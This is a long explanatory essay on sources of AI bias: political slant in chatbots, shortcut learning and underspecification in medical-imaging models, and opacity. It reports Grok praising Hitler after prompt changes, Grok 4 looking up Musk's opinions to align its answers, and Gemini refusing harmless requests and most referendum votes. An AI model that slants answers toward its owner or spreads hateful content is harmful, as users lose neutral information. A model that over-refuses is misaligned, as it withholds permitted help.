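Critics also accuse companies of giving chatbots a political slant. The best-known evidence comes from *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026), which compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East.

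Buyl and colleagues asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people rather than give political opinions, because answers to opinion questions change with small changes in wording. They asked for the descriptions in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as the model supported. They took the people from a database built from Wikipedia, leaving out anyone born before 1850 or dead before 1920. The first prompt was a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its description of Snowden as neutral.

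They then converted the ratings to numbers between 0 and 1. They had also tagged each person with the causes he or she supported or opposed, using 61 tags such as support for the European Union. They averaged the ratings of everyone with a given tag to measure how warmly a model wrote about that cause's supporters in a given language.

The ratings differed by region. Western models wrote more warmly than the others about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while models from Arab countries wrote less warmly about them. Chinese models were especially critical of China's opponents. The ratings also varied with the prompt's language, with Chinese prompts producing more favourable descriptions of pro-China figures and Russian prompts producing more favourable descriptions of people critical of the West.

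The differences were larger when Buyl and colleagues compared American models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The American models were much more favourable towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models towards Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. But because both the builder and the language differ, this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

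Differences between companies in the same country are harder to explain by language. When prompted in English, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusivity and sustainability, while an early version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. Most people would not group those companies that way, which weakens the case that the models reflect their founders' politics.

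Buyl and colleagues inferred from the regional differences that design choices matter as well as the language of the training text. They did not try to identify the causes, because most companies reveal too little about how they build their models. Their list of design choices includes the selection of the corpus, which makes the title of their article less damning than it sounds. A Chinese company might train on a lot of Chinese text because it wants to promote the government's views, or because its customers write in Chinese. In the second case the slant comes from the text, as the data explanation holds, but the finished model could look the same in both. To separate the influence of builders from that of corpora, a researcher would have to vary one and hold the other fixed, or compare base models with their post-trained versions.

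Buyl and colleagues also don't call these differences bias, because that would require a neutral position to measure from. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved" (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026). A political slant counts as bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense only if it unfairly disadvantages someone, such as a candidate whom a chatbot consistently describes in worse terms than a similar rival.

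### Models from different countries often agree

If models took on the values of their makers' countries, Chinese models' survey answers should be closer to Chinese people's than American models' answers are. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models with two surveys that thousands of people in both countries had answered. One contained 36 statements about morality, and the other asked whether 19 actions, such as divorce and euthanasia, could be justified.

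All the models answered more like Americans. On the second survey, this tendency was about a tenth weaker in Chinese models. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the tendency only a little. The Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values, so even a legal duty to slant a model may have little effect on how it answers moral questions.

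Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested the claim of Buyl and colleagues directly and found even closer agreement. Barmettler gave 66 models from five countries the questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates. On a map built from the answers of 184 members of parliament, every model fell within a small area left of centre. The builder's country did not predict a model's position. The leading models from 19 families agreed with one another more (92.3%) than politicians in the same party did (88.6%).

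Barmettler then gave leading models short official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini refused nearly every time, which left eight models. On the questionnaire, these eight had agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist Die Mitte. On the referendums, they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points.

Part of the explanation may be that some models tend to reject changes of any kind. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, and a model from the French company Mistral voted yes on 8. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. If left-wing parties recommend more of the changes on the ballot, a model that usually votes no will seem to have moved right. The comparison is complicated because the questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums only two, but it still undermines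 any claim about a builder's politics that rests on one questionnaire.

Buyl and colleagues may have found national differences where others found so few because the questions covered different subjects. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on 24 disputed issues. All nine leaned the same way on eight of them. But the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government, while the others mostly opposed it. The Chinese government has no stake in the Swiss minimum wage but a considerable one in how people describe Hong Kong's opposition. Builders, or the governments that regulate them, may influence models' answers mainly on the topics they care about. This is an inference from studies with different methods, and nobody has yet tested it with a single method across both kinds of topic.

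Researchers also disagree about why the models converge. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) treats a shared left-wing lean as a likely result of shared training text, much of it from Western websites. Barmettler thinks the agreement between Chinese and Western models is evidence against pre-training data as the cause, and suspects similar post-training methods instead. That argument works only if the companies train on different text, because if they all use much the same web pages, the data could also explain the agreement. If post-training is the cause, it is a strange sort of builder bias, since companies with opposed politics use similar methods and produce models with similar political leanings.

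*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026) compared the influence of model and language in a single experiment, using 11 models, 16 languages and 14 political topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguging against it and ten on neutral instructions. A simple classifier learned to tell the first two sets apart, and its scores showed where the neutral passages fell between them.

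Averaged over the ten prompts, these neutral positions varied far more with language than with model. Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, topic alone for 26%, and everything to do with the model for 12%. But differences in wording between prompts on the same topic in the same language accounted for 88% of all the variation, so the model accounted for 12% of the remaining 12%, or about 1.4% of the total.

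The pattern across languages was also similar from one company's model to the next, so it probably doesn't come from any one builder's politics. But all the models received the same translated prompts, so some of the language effect may come from the translations. The method also compares each model's neutral passages only with that model's own arguments for and against a policy. If a company shifted both sets of arguments in the same direction, the neutral passages could stay in the middle and the slant would not appear.

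Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, tested the effect of language more directly and found a similar result. They asked eight models 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries. The models were more favourable to authoritarian leaders in Mandarin than in English, even though each model had the same builder in both languages.

### Google's image generator

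Comparing finished models gives only indirect evidence of what their builders did. In a few cases, a company has admitted to an intervention and explained its effects.

In February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 received pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped the tool from making pictures of people. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, since users around the world might not want every picture of a football player to show the same ethnicity, but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. Raghavan also said the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

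Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias". The company thus accepted that its own decisions had caused the failure. Its account is good evidence that an institutional choice went wrong, but weaker evidence of a deliberate slant. Google meant to show more varied people, but it had no obvious reason to want inaccurate pictures of history, which embarrassed it. Raghavan wrote only of "tuning", so it is unclear from the statement whether the fault lay in further training or in instructions added to users' requests.

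The case also makes it harder to choose between blaming the data and blaming the builders. Google was trying to prevent a model from showing people of only one type, which is the kind of failure expected from biased data, and the correction caused another failure.

### xAI's instructions to Grok

Grok offers better evidence about instructions, because xAI changed them often and outsiders could see many of the changes. The chatbot answers posts on X, Musk's social network. In February 2025 users found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the company, blamed the change on an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not asked for approval, according to Fortune (2025).

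On 14 May someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", as IT-Online reported. The company promised to publish its system prompts for public review. If xAI's accounts are right, individuals imposed a slant without the company's consent in both episodes.

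Musk's own interventions are harder to describe that way. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his (WVPE, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025).

The New York Times tested how much Grok's instructions affected its answers. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through xAI's developer interface, repeating them with system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the results. In May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, which told it to be "politically incorrect", it blamed the left. A business version without these instructions gave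 more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

This is close to an experimental test of the builder explanation. If the underlying model stayed the same, only the instructions could have changed the answers systematically. A system prompt can change a model's politics quickly and with little effort, but not precisely, and not every answer moved in the direction Musk wanted. By 11 July, more than half had shifted to the right, while about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had shifted to the left, according to the Times's findings as quoted by FlowingData (2025).

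An instruction can have effects that bear little relation to its wording. On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI searched for the cause by ablation, removing parts of the system and observing what changed. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company blamed three passages in the prompt. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others were instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to repeat the views of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

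None of the three passages mentions Hitler or Jews. They triggered antisemitic posts only because the model had already learned how such posts sound and users supplied some of the hatred. xAI said an update had restored these old lines by mistake and was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. But The Decoder reported that the company brought back a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers a week later, on 15 July, so some of the slant was evidently policy, even if the praise of Hitler was not.

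A model can also favour its owner without being told to. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 that July, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when asked for its own. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, so it looked for the company's or Musk's views to align itself with them. This slant came from something the model had learned in training, and the company's remedy, as Willison noted, was to add a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis".

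### Grok and GPT in the 2026 elections

A study in October 2026 found a much sharper political divide between two companies' models. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the American midterm elections, with instructions to give one name and not hedge. *Grok Chooses Republicans and OpenAI Chooses Democrats* (Sizov, 2026) reported that Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, GPT picked the Democrat in 97%, and the two models agreed in fewer than one race in ten.

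The percentages make the models look more partisan than they may be. A model that leans only slightly towards one party in every race will still name that party's candidate nearly every time, so a figure of 97% shows a consistent lean but not necessarily a strong one. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface, and that ChatGPT itself declines to recommend candidates. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get the consumer apps to make recommendations too, and that these largely matched the earlier results.

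In the same study, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no access to the web, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). With access, it drew partly on conservative sources. Its recommendations therefore depended heavily on what it searched for and which sites it relied on. Training, instructions and the contents of the web can all affect both. The researchers also found extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some of Grok's requests. To find out whether those instructions caused the Republican picks, someone would have to repeat the same requests without them, as the Times did with Grok's earlier prompts.

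## The case that models learn spurious patterns

A model can go wrong even if its builders are impartial and its records are accurate. One network detected pneumonia well in chest X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training scans, but did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that appeared on the scans. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, knowing the hospital was enough for a reasonably good guess about the patient. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected this case and many like it, and argued that failures researchers had studied separately were symptoms of a single problem, which they called shortcut learning.

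### How a shortcut passes the usual test

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the objects, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where stars appear instead of what they look like.

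At least three rules fit the training pictures. A model could go by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also pass the usual test on held-back pictures. That test shows whether a model has only memorised its training examples, but not whether it recognises shapes or locations. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes this test but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data.

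Animals take shortcuts too. In one experiment, rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. They had appeared to be telling apart subtle shades of colour, which was odd because rats have poor colour vision.

Some arithmetic shows how training can favour the wrong rule. Suppose a hospital trains a model on equal numbers of scans with and without pneumonia. A shadow on the lung agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of the scans. The lung ward puts a small mark on its scans, and because most of the pneumonia patients are on that ward, the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 95%. Other hospitals use such marks differently:

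| | Accuracy using only the mark | Accuracy using only the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 95% | 90% |
| Hospital that marks scans at random | 50% | 90% |
| Hospital that marks mainly healthy people's scans | 20% | 90% |

At the training hospital, a model that uses only the mark can reach a cross-entropy loss as low as about 0.20, compared with 0.33 for one that uses only the shadow. Training to lower the loss therefore leads the model to rely on the mark.

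Giving the model both pieces of information doesn't solve the problem. If the mark and the shadow err independently, the mark is right in 68% of the cases where they conflict. A model that diagnoses pneumonia when its probability exceeds 50% will therefore follow the mark in every conflict. It will make the same diagnoses as a model that ignores the shadow, and its accuracy will also fall to 50% and 20% elsewhere.

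A shortcut can also be unfair within the training hospital. Suppose the mark always agrees with the diagnosis for 90% of patients, while the other 10%, mostly recent immigrants, come through a separate clinic that marks scans at random. The mark still agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of all cases (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%). A model that relies on the mark will be right about every patient in the majority but only half of those from the separate clinic, whereas a model that relied on the shadow would be right about 90% of each group.

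D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of failure structural, because the best possible model for the training data has to use the cue, so more scans from the same hospital would not help. They cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict cancer because it reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have been based on information that was not in the picture. But the model was supposed to contribute to that judgement, so there would be no ink when it was used.

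### Why training favours simple cues

In the pneumonia example, the cue was the better predictor. Networks can also rely on a cue that predicts no better than the alternatives if it is simpler, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments on artificial data in which each feature alone could predict the label perfectly. The networks used only the simplest one. Performance fell to chance when the researchers scrambled that feature, but stayed perfect when they scrambled all the others. This happened even with one simple feature and 249 complex ones that the networks were capable of learning.

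The loss function is part of the reason models learn spurious patterns. With cross-entropy, the correction an example makes to the model is proportional to the gap between the prediction and the label. If the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the gap is 0.01, one fiftieth of the gap at a probability of 0.5. Once the model can confidently predict most labels from a simple cue, little error remains to drive further learning. Geirhos and colleagues list the loss function as one of four influences on which rule a network learns, along with the network's design, the training data and the method of adjusting its weights.

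Training can lead a model to rely on a spurious cue even when the relevant rule is more accurate. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved this for a simple kind of network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (June 2026). Each example in their data is a long row of +1s and −1s. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither entry predicts the label by itself, so to learn the rule, the network has to combine them. The third entry is the shortcut, and it equals the label in all but a small fraction of the examples. The remaining entries are noise. XOR gives the correct label for every example, including the few that a network copying the third entry would get wrong.

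LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of examples. Almost from the start, the weights on the third entry grow exponentially. The weights that detect XOR also grow, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in each row. Before long the network predicts most examples confidently from the third entry alone. The adjustments then shrink, and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

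As the rows get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut works and to zero on the exceptions. This holds after as much training as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the rows get longer. In simulations with more exceptions, the network eventually learned XOR, although it kept the shortcut in a separate set of neurons. These results show that a model can end up with a shortcut even when it could have learned a better rule, though a small network trained on artificial data can't establish how often this happens in practice.

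Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to think about when more data will help. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, counting both the length of the rule and the cost of listing what the rule leaves uncertain:

total length = length of rule + length of labels given the rule.

Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is wrong 5% of the time, while the correct rule takes 500 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example. With 100 examples, the shortcut and its corrections take about 39 bits, far fewer than the correct rule's 500. The correct rule becomes the shorter description only after about 1,700 examples. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on partly artificial data moved from feature to feature in the order this theory predicts.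 According to the theory, more data can also do harm, because enough examples make it worthwhile to learn complicated cues from the surroundings that won't hold elsewhere.

### Many models that fit equally well

Sometimes the training data do not favour any one rule. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Which model the builders get depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that training starts from.

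Their simplest illustration is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for *D* days. Early on, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so a forecaster can estimate only that difference from the first weeks of data. Growth of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 equally well. About 30% of the population will be ill at the peak in the first case, but less than 5% in the second. A forecaster can't determine which to expect from the early data, however carefully they fit the model. In their simulations, the forecasts of the peak differed by orders of magnitude.

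They found the same problem in large networks when they trained 50 copies of a network that recognises everyday objects, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. Across the copies, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test pictures and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, where accuracy averaged 20%. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones.

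Two of their tests used medical models designed for real patients. They trained ten copies of a network that looks for eye disease caused by diabetes. The copies did about equally well on the standard test but varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data. The researchers checked that the smaller number of images from that camera type did not explain the greater variation.

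They also trained ten copies of a network that identifies skin conditions, and some copies had larger accuracy gaps between skin types than others. This result is much weaker, because only one of the four skin types they tested showed variation that looked systematic (*p* = 0.03). That could easily be chance, and the researchers call the finding exploratory.

Genetic risk scores that work about equally well in one population can differ widely in another. Many genetic variants occur together, so researchers can pick any one of a cluster to represent the rest. D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye by varying these picks. The scores performed about equally well for British participants in a large health database, but their performance varied widely for participants from other backgrounds. A score's performance in the British group barely predicted its performance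 in the other group (a rank correlation of 0.135).

Neither biased records nor a builder's slant can explain differences of this kind. All ten skin models, for example, had the same data, design and goal. If one really does serve some patients worse than another does, the cause is chance, and the builders can be faulted at most for not checking. If many models fit the data equally well, some may also be fairer than others without being less accurate.

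### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A patient's age, sex or race is much harder to remove from a scan than a visible mark, which can easily be cropped out. Networks can infer all three from medical images far better than radiologists can. A model might therefore learn that a disease is common among older patients in its training data and diagnose it partly by recognising old age. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) investigated this in chest X-rays, with smaller tests on pictures of skin and eyes.

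The researchers trained 3,456 models on a collection of 357,167 X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four tasks, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no abnormality. The attributes were age, race, sex, and race and sex together.

Yang and colleagues first tested how much information each model had encoded about the patient's group. A network of this type turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer turns the features into a diagnosis. The researchers froze the features and trained a new, simple layer to predict the patient's group from them. The new layer succeeded for all four attributes, so the features must have contained information about the group, even though the original models were trained only to diagnose disease.

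They then measured the fairness gaps, using the error most likely to harm a patient. For the three diseases, this was the share of affected patients whose disease the model missed. For "no abnormality", it was the share of ill patients whom the model labeled healthy. The gaps between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 were as large as 30 percentage points.

Models that encoded more about an attribute tended to have larger gaps. On the "no abnormality" task, the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for race and sex together. On the collapsed lung task, it was 0.59 for sex. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts, but caution that a model may encode an attribute without using it in its predictions. The correlations don't settle whether these models do use what they encode, because the models were trained with different settings, and some settings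 might have increased both the encoding and the gaps.

Repairs worked well on new X-rays from the same collection. Some gave extra weight to whichever group had the highest loss, while others penalised a network if a second network could identify the patient's group from its features. For enlarged hearts, ordinary training left a gap of about 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults, and these methods could close it with little loss of overall accuracy. On the "no abnormality" task, however, models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, which is how well a predicted risk matches the actual rate of illness.

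The repairs often failed at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five more collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were accurate in Boston were usually accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another three the relationship was positive but weak.

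For example, a model trained on the Californian X-rays looked fair in California, where it wrongly labelled ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate was 0.8 percentage points higher for men and 3.9 points higher for women, so the model missed illness more often in women than in men.

Averaged over 42 tests, Yang and colleagues chose better models for unfamiliar hospitals by picking the one that encoded the least about patients' demographic groups than by picking the one with the smallest fairness gap at its original hospital. This fits the idea that the models were relying on shortcuts, since the link between a group and a disease may change from place to place. This way of choosing doesn't suit every disease, however. Sex causes real differences in breast cancer risk, so a model that couldn't use it would predict that risk less accurately.

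### Testing whether a model uses what it encodes

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, tested whether a diagnostic network that encodes a patient's age also uses it to make diagnoses. They gave the network a second output that predicted age. During training, they strengthened or suppressed the features that helped with this prediction to different degrees, producing 125 versions of the network that ranged from encoding age strongly to barely encoding it. If the network relies on age as a shortcut, the versions that encode it more strongly should be less fair, but if the encoding is only a by-product, changing it should not affect fairness.

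The researchers tried this test on X-rays of patients with and without fluid around the lungs. In the original data, patients with fluid were about three years older on average, and the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness was 0.22. To plant a strong shortcut, they dropped some patients, which widened the age difference to 11 years. The correlation rose to 0.67, so the test detected the shortcut. When they balanced the ages to remove the opportunity for a shortcut, they found no significant correlation.

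The experiment also showed that how well a network encodes age reveals little about how much its performance varies with age. Some networks trained on the balanced data and some trained on the skewed data could predict age equally well, to within about nine years. Yet performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of patients' age in the networks trained on balanced data, compared with 47% in those trained on skewed data.

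Brown and colleagues concluded that models that detected enlarged hearts used a shortcut, because unfairness between Black and white patients rose with how strongly the models encoded race. Some versions were fairer than the original model and just as accurate. The evidence for a shortcut was weaker in a skin model that was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. Changing how strongly it encoded age did not systematically change the unfairness (*p* = 0.07), even though the original model encoded age strongly and acne patients in the data were almost 19 years younger on average than the others. This result doesn't rule out a weak shortcut, but something else probably caused most of the gap. Even when a model is unfair, encodes an attribute and learns from skewed data, a shortcut may not be the main cause of the unfairness.

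### Brain scans and tissue slides

More recent studies looked for demographic shortcuts in other kinds of medical image. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) found that networks could tell an adult's sex from a brain scan with high accuracy, and could also distinguish Black from white people. The researchers then trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease on deliberately skewed samples, where, for example, most of the people with Alzheimer's were women and most of the healthy people were men. The test sample had the opposite skew, so a network that had learned to associate sex with the disease would be wrong more often.

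The networks performed considerably worse after training on samples skewed by sex. The researchers compared maps of the brain regions that the networks relied on and found that the regions that gained importance after skewed training overlapped with those that networks used to identify sex.

The evidence about race is weaker. The main dataset included only 85 Black participants, so Achara and colleagues could not skew the sample as much, and performance fell less. For one of the two network designs, the maps showed no relationship between the regions. Because the researchers created the skews themselves, the study shows that networks will learn a demographic shortcut if the training data contain one, but not how often hospitals' own data do.

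Kun-Hsing Yu and colleagues at Harvard Medical School instead tested four existing models that diagnose cancer from tissue slides, using samples from 20 types of cancer. Their study, published in December 2025, found that the models could extract information about a patient's race, sex or age from a slide, which human pathologists cannot do. The models' accuracy differed between demographic groups in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, they had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, and types of breast cancer in younger patients.

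Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* reports the team's three explanations for the gaps in performance between groups. Some groups had supplied fewer samples. Gaps also appeared between groups with similar numbers of samples, and the researchers attributed some of these to differences in how common a cancer is, since models get more practice diagnosing a cancer in groups where it occurs often. The models also picked up molecular differences between groups. A model might learn to recognise a cancer by a mutation that often accompanies it, and then do worse on patients from a population where that mutation is rare.

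The data explanation clearly fits the shortage of samples. Relying on the mutation is closer to a shortcut, though an unusual one, because the mutation's link to the cancer is real and only its strength varies between groups. A better-balanced dataset might weaken the model's reliance on the mutation, but so might a different training method.

Yu's team tried a training method called FAIR-Path, which rewards a model for using features that separate types of cancer and discourages features that separate demographic groups. Caruso reports that it reduced the disparities by around 88%, without requiring completely representative data. Given the failures Yang and colleagues found at new hospitals, it still needs testing in other places. The Harvard researchers are now working with institutions around the world to measure bias under different local conditions.

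### Whether a shortcut is only biased data

One could blame the data for nearly all of these cases. The pneumonia scans came from hospitals with different rates of disease, the Alzheimer's samples were skewed, and Brown and colleagues removed an age shortcut by balancing the patients' ages. Geirhos and colleagues even use Amazon's résumé programs, which had learned mostly from men's applications, as an example of shortcut learning. On this view, a spurious correlation is a fault in the dataset, so spurious patterns are not a separate explanation from biased data.

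The objection is right that a model can't learn a correlation that its data don't contain, but a dataset usually contains many correlations and doesn't determine which of them a model will rely on. In the images of stars and moons, location predicted the shape, but a convolutional network, which treats all parts of a picture alike, could not have used location as a shortcut.

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, argues that builders' technical choices also change who bears the errors when the data stay the same. The best evidence comes from an experiment on compression, which makes a model small enough for a phone or another device with little memory. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to judge whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. They then trained further networks on the same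 photographs while removing 95% of the weights, a technique called pruning. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the errors did not rise evenly:

| Error | Group | Full model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled blond | Men | 0.93% | 1.39% |
| Wrongly labelled blond | Women | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond hair missed | Men | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond hair missed | Women | 19.1% | 26.8% |

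Hooker and colleagues stress the rate at which the model wrongly labelled people blond, which rose by about 50% for men and only 6% for women. They attribute this to the training photographs, of which blond men made up 0.85% and blond women 14%, and argue that pruning sacrifices accuracy on rare cases to preserve it on common ones. Some figures in the table don't fit that account, since even after pruning the model wrongly labelled men blond less often than it did women, and the rate of missed blond hair rose more for women. Still, the experiment counters the claim that a model merely reflects its data, because the full and pruned models learned from the same photographs but distributed their errors differently.

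Protecting privacy can have a similar effect. To prevent anyone from working out whose records a model used, some builders limit how much any one person's record can change the model and add random noise during training. Hooker cites research in which these measures reduced accuracy most for people with darker skin and for writers of African American English. This happens because a model needs larger corrections to learn from unusual examples, and the limit reduces those corrections. Stopping training early also leaves more errors among rare and difficult examples, because networks tend to learn them late.

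Builders decide whether to compress a model, add noise or stop training early, so this evidence also supports the builder explanation, particularly the part about blind spots. An engineer who prunes a model and checks only its overall accuracy may not know that the errors have shifted. The data matter too, because rare groups are the most exposed, and Hooker accepts that the harm comes from data and model together. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) goes further and reports that simplicity bias can disadvantage a group simply because its examples are harder for the model to learn, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

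Hooker also argues that repairing a dataset is rarely practical, because builders have to know in advance which attribute is causing the trouble and need accurate labels for it and for everything that can stand in for it. With millions of images or pages of text, they rarely have either. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, ran into both problems when they compared ways of correcting shortcuts. Most of the methods needed to know which group each example belonged to, and an automatic tool for finding the groups struggled when one of them was very small. The researchers also could not reliably choose the best version of a repaired model, because too few minority examples were left for checking the results.

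## What opacity adds to the explanation

Builders can't correct for a shortcut if they don't know the model uses it, and often they don't know because they can't tell how the model reaches its predictions. Critics who worry about spurious patterns therefore tend to complain about opacity too. Opacity is a separate problem, though, because it makes it hard to notice the wrong predictions that a shortcut causes.

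A model can be readable and still biased. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, mentions the Burgess model, a 1928 scoring system that predicted who would break the terms of their release. Its rules were easy to understand, but they added points towards a higher risk for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

An opaque model can also be fair. Brown and colleagues' X-ray networks performed far more evenly across ages when trained on balanced data than on skewed data, but they were no easier to interpret, so opacity can't explain the difference.

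Opacity helps explain why a model's bias persists, but it doesn't cause the bias in the way that discriminatory records or a badly chosen goal do. If someone published a complete and accurate account of what every number in a biased hiring model does, the model would still give applicants the same scores until somebody used the account to change it.

Opacity can, however, lead people who use a model to make bad decisions. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. According to Rudin, it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to consider themselves. A judge who assumes that the score already covers it might treat a shoplifter and an armed robber the same way if their scores are equal. The score would be working as intended, but the decision would be wrong because the judge couldn't see what the score left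 out.

Complexity also makes mistakes more likely. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, which people enter from a survey. If they mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three factors, only about 3% would. Rudin calls this a form of procedural unfairness, since two identical people might get different decisions. If the errors are random, this isn't bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense.

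Rudin adds that secrecy weakens the incentive to be careful, because a company can profit from a risk score without facing any consequences when a mistake keeps someone in prison. That would make opacity an indirect cause of flaws in the model. This suspicion is reasonable, but Rudin supports it with examples rather than a comparison of secret and open products.

### Secrecy, lack of knowledge and scale

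In *How the machine thinks* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity. A company or a state may keep an algorithm secret. People may lack the technical knowledge to understand it. Or the algorithm may be opaque because of how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates.

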